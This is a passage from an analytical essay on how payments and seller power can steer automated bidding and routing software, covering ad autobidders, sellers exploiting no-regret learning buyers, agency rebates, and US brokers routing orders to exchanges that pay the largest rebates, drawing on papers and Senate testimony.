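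Suppose a conversion (a sale or sign-up) is worth $10 to the advertiser. A thousand conversions are available for under $1 each, two thousand for under $2, and so on. If the advertiser bids $10 and the seller keeps the reserve at zero, the advertiser gets 10,000 conversions at an average of $5, for a profit of $50,000. But once the seller has seen the bid, it can raise the reserve to $10 and take that entire profit. An advertiser who expects this bids $5. The seller then raises the reserve to $5, so the advertiser gets 5,000 conversions at $5 each and makes a profit of $25,000, and the seller also earns $25,000.

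If the advertiser instead sets a target average cost of $5 per conversion, the seller receives $5 per conversion whatever reserve price it picks, so it can earn more only by selling more conversions. With no reserve, the autobidder can bid up to $10 and buys 10,000 conversions. A reserve of $3 raises the price of the cheap conversions, so the autobidder can buy fewer expensive ones and the total falls to 9,000. The seller therefore sets no reserve, and each side makes $50,000.

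This result depends on the advertiser understating what a conversion is worth to it and on there being only one round of bidding. Mehta and Perlroth note that audits and repeated dealings can also keep a seller to its announced rules. With several bidders, they could not work out the effect on the seller's revenue, but still found that a bidder who distrusts the seller prefers a target.

Advertisers may have reason to misstate their targets even when the seller is honest. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (2023) shows that in first-price auctions an advertiser can sometimes gain by giving its own autobidder a false limit. This incentive disappears if every autobidder must multiply all its values by a single number.

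Li and Tang found a related problem in second-price auctions, where truthful bidding is supposed to be safe. The rival in the earlier example, who values the two impressions at $4 and $14, wins nothing by bidding those values. If it instead bids $7 for the first impression, it still loses that impression, but the autobidder would have to pay $21 for the pair, which would violate its target. The autobidder therefore gives up the second impression, and the rival gets it for no more than $14.

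The trick works because the runner-up's bid sets the winner's price, and the winner adjusts its other bids according to what it has paid. The runner-up can gain from this only across several auctions, but it doesn't need a target of its own to do so. Li and Tang conclude that truthful bidding is secure only when the other bidders do not react to one's bids. They also prove that an advertiser that raises its target return can win more value, once the market has settled again, than it did with the lower target.

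Li and Tang's finding about experiments may matter more to anyone trying to measure steering. Platforms often test a change by applying it to some campaigns and comparing them with the rest. Li and Tang show that such tests can be biased in these markets because the treated campaigns change prices for the untreated ones.

### Selling to a bidder that learns

An autobidder with a return target follows a rule that a seller can write down. Other bidding software starts with no rule for the particular auction and learns which bids are profitable. A learning algorithm is no-regret if, over many rounds, its average payoff falls short of that of the best single action in hindsight by an amount that shrinks to zero. This property does not guarantee protection against exploitation, because it compares the learner only with fixed actions at the prices it actually faced, and the seller may have chosen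 those prices in response to the learner.

Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, showed how much a seller can gain from that gap. Earlier work had found that most bidders on Microsoft's Bing behaved consistently with no-regret learning, which gave them an empirical reason to study such buyers. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) likewise observes that bids in frequent ad auctions move in cycles and look as if algorithms produced them.

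Their result covers learners they call mean-based, which almost never choose an action whose total past payoff is well below the best action's. Several standard algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which shifts probability toward actions with higher past payoffs.

In one example, a buyer sees one item in each of 1,200 rounds. The item is worth 25 cents to the buyer in half of the rounds, 50 cents in a quarter and $1 in a quarter. A seller who posts one fixed price can earn at most $300. Instead, the seller lets the buyer bid either nothing or $1. When the buyer bids $1, the seller gives the item away free in the first 600 rounds and charges the full dollar after that.

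The learner keeps a separate score for each value of the item. When the item is worth $1, bidding $1 never loses money. When it is worth 50 cents, the learner gained 50 cents per round in the free rounds and now loses 50 cents per round, so its score reaches zero only at the end and it keeps buying. When the item is worth 25 cents, the learner gained 25 cents per round and now loses 75, so it stops buying after round 800. The seller earns $200 between rounds 600 and 800, when the learner always buys, and another $200 in the last 400 rounds, when it buys half the time, for a total of $400 instead of $300.

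The seller can take nearly the full $600 that the items are worth to the buyer by offering more bid levels and choosing when each level is free and when it is expensive. The seller doesn't need to know how often each value occurs.

The free rounds work roughly like an introductory reward, building a record of success that keeps the learner buying after the offer ends. But the seller funds them without an outside sponsor and recovers the money through later prices.

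No real platform is likely to run an auction where bidders can profit by bidding more than the item is worth to them. Braverman and colleagues therefore also considered buyers who never bid above their value. Against these buyers, the seller does best with a first-price auction whose reserve falls over time. In the same example, the reserve is 50 cents for the first 400 rounds and 25 cents after that. A buyer who values the item at $1 keeps bidding 50 cents to the end, because 25-cent bids start winning too late for their total profit to catch up. The seller earns $350.

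Braverman and colleagues point out that search engines generally don't publish their formulas for reserve prices, and mention anecdotal evidence that these prices change over time even for a keyword with a single bidder. Neither point shows that a platform has used a reserve price to exploit a learner.

### Better learners, and limits on the seller

By round 800, the buyer in this example has learned to stop paying $1 for an item worth 25 cents, but it still pays $1 for an item worth 50 cents. Braverman and colleagues built a no-regret algorithm that also compares its results at each value with what it would have achieved by acting as it did at lower values. The seller can't earn more in the long run from a buyer using this algorithm than it would by charging the best fixed price.

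*From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) presents a simpler defense that works with any no-regret algorithm, including multiplicative weights. The bidder learns cutoffs instead of a separate bid for each value. For example, it might bid nothing for the least valuable 60% of impressions, 25 cents for the next 30% and 50 cents for the top 10%. The algorithm updates these shares according to how a small change in each would have affected profit. If every bidder does this, the seller's average revenue cannot stay above that of the best truthful auction, even if the seller changes the auction format every round. The proof assumes that a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning and that a bidder can always pay nothing by bidding zero.

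*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) compares what a player can earn against a learner in general games with the player's Stackelberg value, the most it could earn by announcing a strategy in advance and letting the other side respond as well as possible. Against any no-regret learner, the player can earn at least about that much per round. In some games, the player can earn more against a mean-based learner. The player cannot earn more if the learner has only two actions, if one side's gain is always the other's loss, or if the learner has no swap regret, meaning that it could not have gained by replacing every use of one action with another.

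The two-action case covers a bot that can quote only 1 cent or 2 cents from the midpoint. If the bot used a no-regret algorithm against one opponent, the opponent could not use clever timing to earn more than its Stackelberg value, though even that value can be costly to the bot.

Finding the best way to exploit a learner may also be impractical. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) proved that, unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can always come close to the best sequence of moves against a mean-based learner, even when the player knows the learner's exact rule and may randomize. This is a worst-case result for games of arbitrary structure, so it does not prevent a seller in the auction above from exploiting a learner by giving items away and then charging for them.

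### False reports and unstable markets

A seller can also influence a learner without changing prices, by misreporting what happened in an auction. *Do Not Trust the Auctioneer* (Foscari, Tullii and Perchet, 2026) models a first-price auction in which the highest real bid wins, but a losing bidder sees the higher of the true competing bid and a randomly drawn fake one. The fake bid makes competition look stronger, which raises later bids.

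Suppose an impression is worth $10 to a bidder, and the competing bid is $2 three quarters of the time and $6 otherwise. A $2 bid (with ties going to the bidder) earns $8 three quarters of the time, or $6 on average. A $6 bid always earns $4, so the bidder should bid $2. Now suppose the bidder learns from past reports in which the platform inserted a fake $6 bid half the time. Competing bids of $2 appear in only 37.5% of the records, so a $2 bid seems to earn $3 on average and the bidder switches to $6. Its average profit falls from $6 to $4 per auction.

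A bidder that suspects this can ignore the reports and learn only from whether it won, but it will learn more slowly. Foscari and colleagues measure regret as the total profit lost, over T auctions, relative to the best bid for each impression. With honest reports, good algorithms keep regret to around √T. Without usable reports, it grows like T^(2/3). If an impression is worth at most 1, then over a million auctions, leaving out constants and logarithms, regret is 1,000 with honest reports and 10,000 without usable ones.

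Their algorithm recovers some of the difference by correcting for the fakes. If γ is the probability that the fake bid is low enough to leave the real one visible, regret grows like

the smaller of T^(2/3) and √T / γ^(1/4).

When γ is one in sixteen, the figure for a million auctions is about 2,000. Foscari and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors, when the bids still worth testing form a single range. These results assume that the bidder knows how the fake bids are distributed, which a real advertiser would not. They present no evidence that an ad platform falsifies reports, and note that major auction sites prohibit fake bids.

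Court records are the obvious place to look for hidden changes to real auctions. In April 2025 a federal court in Virginia ruled that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for publishers' ad-selling software and for ad exchanges, and had unlawfully tied the two products together. The government failed to prove its claim about a third market, advertiser tools. The violations were excluding rivals and tying products, so the ruling does not establish that Google deceived bidders in the way Foscari and colleagues model. The court held a separate hearing on remedies in September 2025.

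A separate lawsuit led by Texas comes closer to the theory. The states alleged that Google used buyers' past bids to set individual reserve prices without telling the buyers. Braverman and colleagues give their seller this power, but an allegation in a complaint is much weaker evidence than a finding.

Even a seller with that power may find the market hard to predict. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) proved in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* that autobidders with return targets can behave chaotically in second-price auctions. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference in the starting point grows exponentially until long-range forecasts are useless. This can happen with just two autobidders and two items if each autobidder makes large enough adjustments between rounds. For continuous adjustments, the proof uses a much more elaborate market, built to imitate an electronic circuit known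 to behave chaotically.

Chaos limits plans that depend on bids far in the future, but it does less to stop a seller who can see the current bids from using them to price the next impression. It also doesn't necessarily make the market wasteful. Anagnostides and colleagues cite earlier proofs that certain closely related autobidders together achieve at least half of the best possible welfare, whether or not their bids settle down. Welfare here counts only value that advertisers could pay for.

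### Payments to the people who choose the settings

Many advertisers hire an agency to buy their ads, and the agency may choose the autobidder's target. An agency that runs several clients' campaigns can also stop them from bidding against each other. *On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models a group of autobidders in which only the one with the highest value enters each auction. If two clients bid $10 and $8 and the best outside bid is $5, the winner pays $8 when both enter and $5 when only the higher bidder does. Guan and colleagues prove that, for a common family of autobidding algorithms, this coordination never lowers the group's total value in the long run. It also improves each client's return if the group's top two values are strong enough compared with outside bids and the clients' values follow the same distribution.

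The agency described by Guan and colleagues works only for its clients. In the example, though, coordination costs the seller $3, so the seller would gain by paying the agency anything less than $3 to keep the clients bidding separately. Guan and colleagues do not consider such a payment. Aggarwal and colleagues do model payments to bidders. In their model, for some return targets, the seller's best auction has no reserve price and pays bidders a subsidy to take part. That money goes to the advertiser, who also pays for the ads, so it creates no conflict between an advertiser and its agent.

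In 2016 the investigations firm K2 Intelligence published a study of US media buying for the Association of National Advertisers, a trade body for companies that buy advertising. K2 interviewed about 150 people in confidence and reported that undisclosed practices, including cash rebates from media companies to agencies, were pervasive in its sample. Its sources described rebates of 1.67% to about 20% of spending on the media concerned.

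K2's sources also described agencies that bought ad space and resold it to clients at markups of roughly 30% to 90%. Some said that agencies had pressured their buyers to put clients' money into this space, or rewarded them for doing so, whether or not it suited the client. Their testimony therefore concerns steering as well as payment, but the buyers were people, and the study did not measure what clients lost.

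The agencies' trade body, the 4A's, objected that the report was anonymous, inconclusive and one-sided. Anonymity does make the accounts hard to check, and K2 did not draw a random sample, so its interviews cannot show what share of agencies took rebates. The interviews are better evidence that the practice existed in several forms.

*The Acceleration of Principal Media*, a 2024 report from the advertisers' association, examined reselling again. In principal media, the agency owns the ad space it sells and profits from the difference between what it paid and what the client pays. The report warned advertisers about the conflict of interest and the lack of transparency. Agencies reply that clients agree to these deals by contract and often get cheaper space through them. The warning and the reply can both be right, since a client can get a discount on space it didn't need.

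Google's partner program can reward agencies for switching accounts to automated bidding. Google Ads gives each account an "optimization score" from 0 to 100% and recommends changes that can raise it, such as making that switch or increasing a budget. Under rules that took effect in 2022, an agency needed a score of at least 70%, $10,000 of managed spending over 90 days and certified staff to qualify as a Google Partner, a status that brings a badge and other benefits.

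When Google first announced the rule in 2020, agencies protested that it would reward them for following Google's advice over their own judgment. Google postponed the rule and said that an agency could raise its score by either applying or dismissing recommendations. An agency that reads and rejects every recommendation therefore loses nothing. The reward could still affect agencies that find it easier to accept recommendations than to review them, but the rule alone does not show how many accepted them for that reason, or whether their clients paid more as a result.

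To apply such a reward to the two-auction example, suppose the agency receives a hidden rebate of 10% of spending. If it sets the target at $2 of value per dollar, the autobidder buys one impression for $4, the client makes $6 and the agency gets 40 cents. If it sets the target at break-even, the autobidder buys both impressions for $18, the client makes $2 and the agency gets $1.80. By choosing break-even, the agency gets $1.40 more and its client makes $4 less. The autobidder meets its target in both cases, so a report that it did so would not reveal the loss.

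None of the models above includes this rebate, and neither K2's interviews nor Google's rules show that a payment led an agency to set an autobidder target that left a client worse off. The connection between payments and client losses is therefore a plausible inference from two separate bodies of evidence. Testing it would require contracts that show what an agency received, a log of the targets it set, and comparable campaigns run by agencies that received nothing.

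## Brokers' order routing and exchange rebates

US stockbrokers have left better records than ad agencies of the payments they received and the choices their software made. When a customer enters an order, the broker's order router, an early kind of deployed agent, decides which exchange or trading firm gets it. TD Ameritrade handled roughly 400,000 trades a day in 2014, according to testimony in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Conflicts of Interest, Investor Loss of Confidence, and High Speed Trading* (2014), too many for staff to route by hand. Most brokers charged a fixed commission and kept whatever the exchange paid. Rule 606 also required brokers to publish quarterly reports of where they sent their orders.

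### Where the brokers sent their orders

A broker that wants to earn as much as possible from exchanges and trading firms should sell its customers' market orders to wholesalers, because most exchanges charge a take fee on those orders. Wholesalers are firms that pay brokers for retail orders and usually trade against those orders themselves. Limit orders that have to wait earn a rebate, so the broker should send them to the exchange that pays the largest one.

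Battalio and colleagues looked for this pattern in the Rule 606 reports of ten well-known national brokers for the last quarter of 2012. The four that fit it were Ameritrade, E\*Trade, Fidelity and Scottrade. Five of the other six sent both market and limit orders to wholesalers.

The reports put all limit orders in one category, although some trade at once. (If the best offer to sell is $10.00, a limit order to buy at up to $10.05 doesn't have to wait.) Battalio and colleagues assumed that the limit orders going to wholesalers were the ones that trade at once. On that assumption, Battalio testified, three of the four brokers sent every waiting order to the single exchange that paid the most. TD Ameritrade confirmed at the hearing that all of its customers' waiting orders that quarter went to Direct Edge, which paid the highest rebate. The SEC (2016), the US securities regulator, proposed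 making brokers report the two kinds of limit order separately, along with the rebates they received.

### Why orders at a high-rebate exchange fill late

The exchange that pays makers the highest rebate also tends to charge takers the highest fee. When two exchanges show the same price, takers go to the cheaper one first, so an order at the high-rebate exchange has to wait until takers have used up the orders at the other.

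Suppose the best bid for a stock is $10.00, and two customers are each waiting to buy 100 shares at that price, one on each exchange. The table shows what happens to their orders over ten hypothetical mornings.

| What happens | Mornings | Order at low-rebate exchange | Order at high-rebate exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few sellers arrive, then the price rises 5 cents | 4 | Fills, gains $5 | Does not fill |
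| Many sellers arrive, then the price falls 5 cents | 4 | Fills, loses $5 | Fills, loses $5 |
| No sellers arrive, and the price rises 5 cents | 2 | Does not fill | Does not fill |

The order at the low-rebate exchange fills on eight mornings and breaks even overall. The order at the high-rebate exchange fills on only four, and the price falls after each fill. The customer loses $20 in total on that second order, while a broker that keeps a rebate of 0.29 cents a share collects $1.16.

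Both customers lose on the same four mornings, but the second customer misses the four good fills that would have made up for those losses. If that customer still wants the shares after the price has risen, they have to pay more, or as Battalio put it, "cancel and chase the market up".

Brad Katsuyama, who ran the trading venue IEX, told the Senate subcommittee that orders also fill late because a high rebate attracts other makers. The customer's order then waits in a longer queue at the exchange that takers visit last.

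The delay doesn't always matter. If the price falls below $10.00, both orders fill. If a customer offers a better price than anyone else, there is no line, and Katsuyama considered it reasonable to collect the rebate then. Battalio said the choice of exchange mattered most in heavily traded stocks, where the lines are longest, and suggested that in certain stocks it made a difference perhaps 10% or 20% of the time.

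### Racing identical orders

To measure the effect, Battalio and colleagues obtained order records from a major investment bank whose routing software sometimes displayed orders on several exchanges at once. The orders in the data made up about 1.5% of average daily trading volume. The researchers picked out pairs of orders to buy or sell the same stock at the same price and time on different exchanges, so market conditions were identical within each pair and the exchange was the main difference.

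They treated each pair as a race. An exchange won if its order filled and the other didn't, or if its order filled sooner. They also compared realized spreads, which measure whether the price moved for or against the maker after a trade. For a purchase, the realized spread is

2 × (midpoint five minutes after the trade − price paid).

A customer who buys at $10.00 just before the midpoint drops to $9.95 has a realized spread of −10 cents. In the invented example, the average realized spread is zero at the low-rebate exchange and −10 cents at the high-rebate one.

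In nearly every comparison, the exchange with the lower take fee won more races and had the higher average realized spread. Battalio told the subcommittee that the difference in fill rates could be as large as 25% for certain stocks in certain circumstances. He did not say whether he meant 25 percentage points or a quarter of the fills.

The bank's software chose when to display orders in two places, so the pairs may not represent trading in general. Battalio and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis on public records of US trades and quotes, controlling for market conditions and each order's characteristics, and found a similar pattern. Battalio also testified that an operator of two exchanges with different fee schedules had checked a couple of weeks of retail orders and found the same result, and Katsuyama said he had seen it in tests with his former employer's own money.

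Battalio and colleagues lacked data from the retail brokers themselves, which they had spent two years trying to get. More recent work suggests that the effect on retail customers may be smaller than the races imply. *Retail Limit Orders*, published in the Review of Finance, reports that about 65% of retail limit orders fill in the stocks of large and medium-sized companies, and about 60% in those of small ones, but that customers place most of these orders behind the best available quote. An order to buy at $9.90 when the best bid is $10.00 isn't yet competing with other orders at the best bid. If the price drops to $9.90, the order joins the best bid and the choice of exchange starts to matter.

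### The brokers' defense

TD Ameritrade's chief executive, Fredric Tomczyk, said the company considered payments "after and only after seeking best execution", according to InvestmentNews' *TD Ameritrade lifts profits, pushes back on high-frequency trading*. Best execution is a broker's legal duty to seek the most favorable terms reasonably available for a customer's order.

Steven Quirk, a senior vice president, told the Senate subcommittee that a committee at the company judged exchanges on the chance of a better price, the speed and likelihood of a fill, and other factors. He said the committee considered payments only for exchanges that passed. He also said that customers who placed limit orders wanted other traders to see those orders, and that customers could choose the exchange themselves.

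Senator Carl Levin, the chairman, pointed out how often this process had led to the exchange that paid the most. In the last quarter of 2012 it was Direct Edge every time. In the first quarter of 2014 all of the disclosed waiting orders went to Direct Edge or LavaFlow, the two venues that appeared to pay the highest rebates. Quirk agreed that the company's judgment "virtually" always favored the best payer, though he said that in one quarter after 2012 it had used several exchanges, some of which did not pay the highest rate. Levin asked Thomas Farley, the president of the New York Stock Exchange, whether his exchange had been consistently worse than Direct Edge for retail orders. Farley, who had an obvious interest in the answer, said no.

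Quirk estimated that exchange rebates had brought in $80 million the year before. Two days later the company corrected the figure to $36 million.

The routing reports can't show whether the rebate caused these choices. All four witnesses on Quirk's panel agreed that brokers could reach different conclusions about which exchange was best, and a committee might have preferred Direct Edge for its reliability. But the committee also judged exchanges on fill rates, which tended to be worse at high-rebate exchanges. If payments came last, it is hard to see why orders kept going to the exchange with the largest rebate.

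### When an options exchange changed its prices

Better evidence of cause comes from an exchange that changed its payments while brokers were already using it. An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell shares at a set price. Wholesalers can buy retail options orders from brokers, but these, unlike stock orders, must still trade on an exchange.

The Philadelphia Stock Exchange moved some of its most active options to maker-taker pricing in 2010 and 2011, then moved nearly all of them back to a system in which customers paid no take fee and brokers could receive payment for market orders. *Do (Should) Brokers Route Standing Limit Orders Seeking to Trade U.S. Equity Options...* (Battalio, Griffith and Van Ness, 2017) studies the move back. For the options that moved back, the typical number of customer market orders arriving at Philadelphia rose and the number of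 waiting orders fell, relative to options whose pricing had not changed.

After the Philadelphia exchange stopped paying for waiting orders, some brokers sent fewer of them there, even though the market orders that could fill them had become more plentiful. The waiting orders that brokers still sent to Philadelphia became more likely to fill, relative to the comparison group. Part of that improvement may be a result of the drop in waiting orders, since each one had fewer others to compete with. Still, the brokers' response is strong evidence that the payments had steered their routing.

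Battalio, Griffith and Van Ness also cite an earlier study of the opposite change. When Philadelphia adopted maker-taker pricing in 2010, retail customers' share of trading in the affected options dropped by 29%.

They compared the quality of fills for identical orders at Philadelphia and at the Nasdaq Options Market, whose take fee of 45 cents a contract was the highest of any options exchange.

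| Races won by Philadelphia | Before the move back | After |
|---|---|---|
| All options | 84.57% | 86.95% |
| More actively traded options | 77.27% | 85.48% |

Philadelphia won most races even before the change because its take fee was already lower than Nasdaq's. After the change, it took further trades from the Chicago Board Options Exchange rather than the International Securities Exchange, which had been cheaper for takers than Philadelphia until then. Undercutting the International Securities Exchange therefore probably doesn't explain the gain. Battalio, Griffith and Van Ness conclude that waiting orders did better because they could now meet market orders that wholesalers had bought from retail brokers. Retail traders seldom know where the price is heading, so trading against them carries less adverse selection.

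Brokers' routing reports suggest that many brokers passed up this benefit. In late 2012, Fidelity sent more than 45% of its options orders to maker-taker exchanges with high take fees. Market orders made up less than 4% of those orders, compared with just over 25% of all Fidelity's options orders. Other brokers sent both market and limit orders to exchanges that bought order flow, as the published version of the study, *Do (Should) Brokers Route Limit Orders to Options Exchanges That Purchase Order Flow?* (2020), also reports.

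### Payments from wholesalers

Wholesalers will also pay more for market orders when brokers sell them separately from waiting orders, because a wholesaler that holds a customer's waiting order can't trade for itself at the same price until it has filled that order. Battalio, Griffith and Van Ness report that Ameritrade, which split its orders, received $213 million in order flow payments in 2013, while Charles Schwab, which appeared to route by stock, received about $100 million. The two brokers had different customers and volumes, so splitting may not account for the whole gap.

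Prices had changed by the second quarter of 2024. In its routing report for that quarter, TD Ameritrade (2024) disclosed that wholesalers paid it up to 0.37 cents a share for waiting orders in listed stocks and up to 0.10 cents for orders that could trade at once. Every wholesaler paid the same rate for the same kind of order. Equal rates remove a broker's financial reason to prefer one wholesaler to another, but the broker may still prefer wholesalers to an exchange that pays less.

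Researchers can test wholesalers more directly than exchanges because they can place the orders themselves. In *Who is Minding the Store?*, Huang, Jorion and colleagues (2024) placed identical market orders for stocks at the same moment through six brokers, making about 172,000 trades worth $22.4 million between December 2021 and May 2023. They say they did not rely on published statistics partly because wholesalers might tailor their service to the narrow measures by which brokers judge them. If so, wholesalers could exploit the predictability of a router that rewards them for a good score on one measure.

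In 2024 three of the same researchers ran a similar experiment with about 7,000 options trades. According to the summary by CXO Advisory, buying and then selling cost an average of 3.9% of the position. The cost ranged from about zero at Vanguard to 7% at Robinhood, and was higher at brokers that received larger payments for their orders. The brokers used some or all of the same five wholesalers, so the differences are less likely to come from the wholesalers' general skill. But the experiment covered only six brokers, so some other difference between them could explain the pattern.

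*Empirical Research on U.S. Retail Options Markets*, a staff report from the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, objects that the experiment used market orders without considering how often retail options traders use them. That limits how far the average cost applies to other customers, but it doesn't explain why identical orders cost more at some brokers than at others.

Payments can also affect which products a broker wants its customers to trade. Ernst and Spatt (2023) report in *Payment for Order Flow and the Retail Trading Experience* that two thirds of all payment for order flow comes from options, at much higher rates than for stocks. A broker therefore earns much more when a customer trades options instead of stocks, and this incentive exists before any router picks an exchange.

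### Lower commissions and better quotes

If brokers used rebates to cut commissions, customers may have got their money back. At the Senate hearing, Senator Ron Johnson argued that the sums were trivial. He said the conflict concerned 30 or 40 cents on a $2,000 trade, and that commissions had fallen from hundreds of dollars to about $10.

Battalio replied that the main cost to a customer was the missed trade. He cited research by Goldman Sachs and others that estimated the cost of poor routing at 0.03% to 0.05% over a day, or 60 cents to $1 on Johnson's trade. If that is right, the customer would be worse off on average even if the broker passed on a full 30-cent rebate. But the figures are secondhand and may not fit small retail orders. Battalio also noted that a low commission doesn't help a customer whose order never fills, though a frequent trader might gain on some orders what was lost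 on others.

A broker also earns no commission on an unfilled order, as Joseph Ratterman, the head of the exchange company BATS, pointed out. This protects customers less on larger orders. Suppose the commission is $10 per order, one exchange pays makers 30 cents per 100 shares and another charges them 15 cents. On a 100-share order, the broker earns $10.30 from a fill at the first exchange and $9.85 at the second, so it should prefer the second if orders there fill 5% more often. On a 1,000-share order, it earns $13.00 at the first and $8.50 at the second, so orders at the second would have to fill 53% more often. The protection is weaker still if customers who miss a trade come back with a new order and pay the commission anyway.

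Ratterman defended rebates mainly by arguing that they encourage makers to offer better prices, which helps everyone. Racing equally priced orders can't test this because it leaves out any improvement in price. Katsuyama credited narrower spreads to better technology and smaller price steps. *Make and Take Fees in the U.S. Equity Market*, a study of US stock exchanges, found no link between fee structure and changes in quoted spreads. It also found that raising the take fee reduces an exchange's trading volume more than raising the make fee does, which fits the explanation for late fills.

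Ratterman's case looks better in options. Battalio, Griffith and Van Ness describe a 2016 study by Anand, Hua and McCormick of Arca, a maker-taker exchange. When Arca and an exchange that paid for order flow both had the best price, about 84% of trades went to the one that paid. But most trades on Arca happened when its price was better, and Anand and colleagues concluded that maker-taker pricing had improved results for investors. Rebates could therefore help customers who take offers while hurting those whose brokers send waiting orders to collect the rebates.

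Another objection is that Battalio's measures ignore the rebate. Markets Media's *Quantifying the Cost of Maker Taker Markets* argues that prices before fees leave out much of the economics of a trade. For a trader who receives the rebate, it can make up for a longer wait at a high-rebate exchange, much as in the models where fee splits are neutral. But a retail customer on a fixed commission waits longer without receiving the rebate, which goes to the broker.

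### Who gains from a late fill

The races show that customers' orders did worse where rebates were higher, but they don't show who traded against those orders or why. A seller who goes to the low-fee exchange first may only be trying to save a fraction of a cent. In the ten-morning example, as in Cimon's model, the broker's choice benefits the broker and the maker who takes the customer's place, but earns nothing extra for sellers who foresee a fall in the price.

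Katsuyama described a different situation to the subcommittee, in which a trader could profit by predicting where a router would send an order next. Suppose a fund wants to buy 100,000 shares of Intel, exchanges together offer 100,000 at $21, and the broker's router always starts at an exchange that pays takers and shows only 10,000 shares. A fast trader with shares for sale there learns from the first trade that a large buyer has arrived, and can guess which exchange comes next. Senator John McCain said the trader could then race ahead, buy the remaining shares and sell them to the fund at a higher price.

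Katsuyama had run trading at a large broker, so he knew these routers well, but IEX competed with exchanges that paid rebates. He said predictable routing led to fewer fills and worse results for clients, but he named no trader and gave no figures for the losses. By his own account, order size matters. A customer who wants only 200 shares can buy them all at the first exchange while the broker collects its payment, leaving no second order for a fast trader to anticipate.

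## What happened when exchanges changed their fees

Exchanges differ in speed, reliability and clientele as well as in fees, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the rebate. When a single exchange changes its fees, those other features mostly stay the same. If trading then changes in the affected stocks but not in similar ones, the fee is the likely cause. Philadelphia's return to its old options pricing made one such comparison possible. An earlier change in Toronto made a better one possible, because in some stocks the exchange changed how it split the fee while the total stayed about the same.

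### Toronto introduces a rebate

Until October 2005, the Toronto Stock Exchange charged takers 0.02% of the value of each trade and neither charged nor paid makers. On October 1 it moved the stocks that were also listed on Nasdaq or the American Stock Exchange to maker-taker pricing. Takers in those stocks paid 0.40 Canadian cents a share, makers received 0.275 cents, and the exchange kept the remaining 0.125 cents. In Toronto's other stocks, makers still paid nothing and the taker fee fell to about 0.018%.

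Malinova and Park (2015), in *Subsidizing Liquidity*, compared 65 stocks that switched with 65 that did not, from two months before the change to two months after it. They matched each pair on share price, company size and how evenly brokers shared the business of posting offers. For spreads and other measures, they estimated the effect as

(gap between the pair after the change) − (gap between the pair before it).

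A day of bad news for the whole market moves both stocks and mostly drops out of this calculation.

The new charge was a fixed amount per share, so its effect on the exchange's total fee depended on the share price. On a $20 share, 0.018% is about 0.36 cents, so the switch to 0.125 cents lowered the total fee. On a $3 share, 0.018% is about 0.05 cents, so the total fee more than doubled. The old and new fees were equal at a share price of $6.875. Malinova and Park therefore looked separately at 22 stocks priced between $4.36 and $12.05, whose average total fee did not change relative to the comparison stocks. In this group only the split of the fee changed, which is the case the neutrality result covers.

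The effective spread, which is twice the distance between the trade price and the midpoint, fell in these 22 stocks by 0.11% of the share price. That saves about 0.77 cents for someone who buys and then sells a $7 share, while their taker fees are about 0.55 cents higher than for a stock that did not switch. Malinova and Park found no clear change in takers' costs after fees, although this arithmetic puts takers slightly ahead. In the stocks where the total fee rose, takers' costs after fees rose. Both findings fit Colliard and Foucault's model, in which makers pass the rebate on through better quotes.

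Traders in Toronto changed how they traded, contrary to the same model's prediction. In the 22 stocks, market orders became a larger share of all orders and the number of trades rose. Dollar volume also rose, although the evidence for this was weak. Retail traders posted fewer waiting orders, even though they never received the payment to makers. (Malinova and Park had no list of retail traders, so they looked for frequent tiny trades and little short selling, and classified 337 of 2,833 trader identifiers as retail.) Brolley and Malinova's model predicts this drop for customers on a flat commission, who see the narrower spread but not the higher taker fee.

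The switch probably also helped makers by reducing their losses to adverse selection, because less-informed traders placed more of the market orders. Before the change, the price moved by an average of 0.24% after a retail market order in these stocks and by 0.55% after other traders' market orders.

Malinova and Park found no sign that the rebate shifted trading costs from one group of traders to another. Their measure of cost leaves out commissions, though, and brokers that faced higher taker fees could have raised commissions after the two months they studied. The Toronto exchange also did not choose the stocks at random. Malinova and Park think it wanted to match Nasdaq's pricing in stocks that people could trade in either country, and such stocks may respond to a rebate more strongly than others. The study also did not separate human traders from programs, so it is evidence that quotes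 respond to rebates, but not that software in particular does.

### Nasdaq cuts its own rebate

In 2015 Nasdaq tried the reverse in a small set of stocks. It cut both the taker fee and the rebate but kept the difference between them at 0.01 cents a share, so again only the split changed. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Stock exchange rebates*, Nasdaq wanted to know whether fees and rebates were driving traders away from its displayed order book, so it chose heavily traded stocks that often traded off the exchanges. The researchers who analyzed the experiment concluded that rebates make markets deeper, with more shares waiting at the quoted prices, but also slow trading. That fits Katsuyama's explanation that orders fill late because high rebates lengthen the line.

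Only Nasdaq cut its rebate, so makers who wanted a larger one could post the same orders on a rival exchange. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how rebates move orders between exchanges than of what would happen if every exchange stopped paying them. Results from heavily traded stocks also may not apply to thinly traded ones, where makers may need more encouragement to post any orders at all.

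### Fee splits at nine exchanges

*The Effect of Maker-Taker Fees on Investor Order Choice and Execution Quality* (O'Donoghue, 2015) covered far more of the market but had no comparison group. The study used monthly reports on how orders fared in 4,236 stocks on nine US exchanges from March 2009 to December 2011. O'Donoghue used regressions to relate these results to each exchange's fees, adjusting for each stock's price, turnover and volatility and for lasting differences between exchanges.

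O'Donoghue divided the taker fee by the amount the exchange keeps, to separate the split from the total. An exchange that keeps 0.04 cents a share could charge takers 0.05 cents and pay makers 0.01, for a ratio of 1.25, or charge 0.30 and pay 0.26, for a ratio of 7.5. When the ratio was higher, spreads were narrower and market orders made up a larger share of all orders, as in Toronto.

Waiting orders at the best price also filled more often when the ratio was higher. This can be true even though orders fill late at high-rebate exchanges, because the two findings come from different comparisons. Battalio and colleagues checked which of two identical orders, placed at the same moment on different exchanges, filled first. O'Donoghue related average fill rates to the fees exchanges charged, and those averages depend on what other traders do. If customers post fewer offers and accept more, the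 remaining offers can fill more often, even at an exchange that takers visit last.

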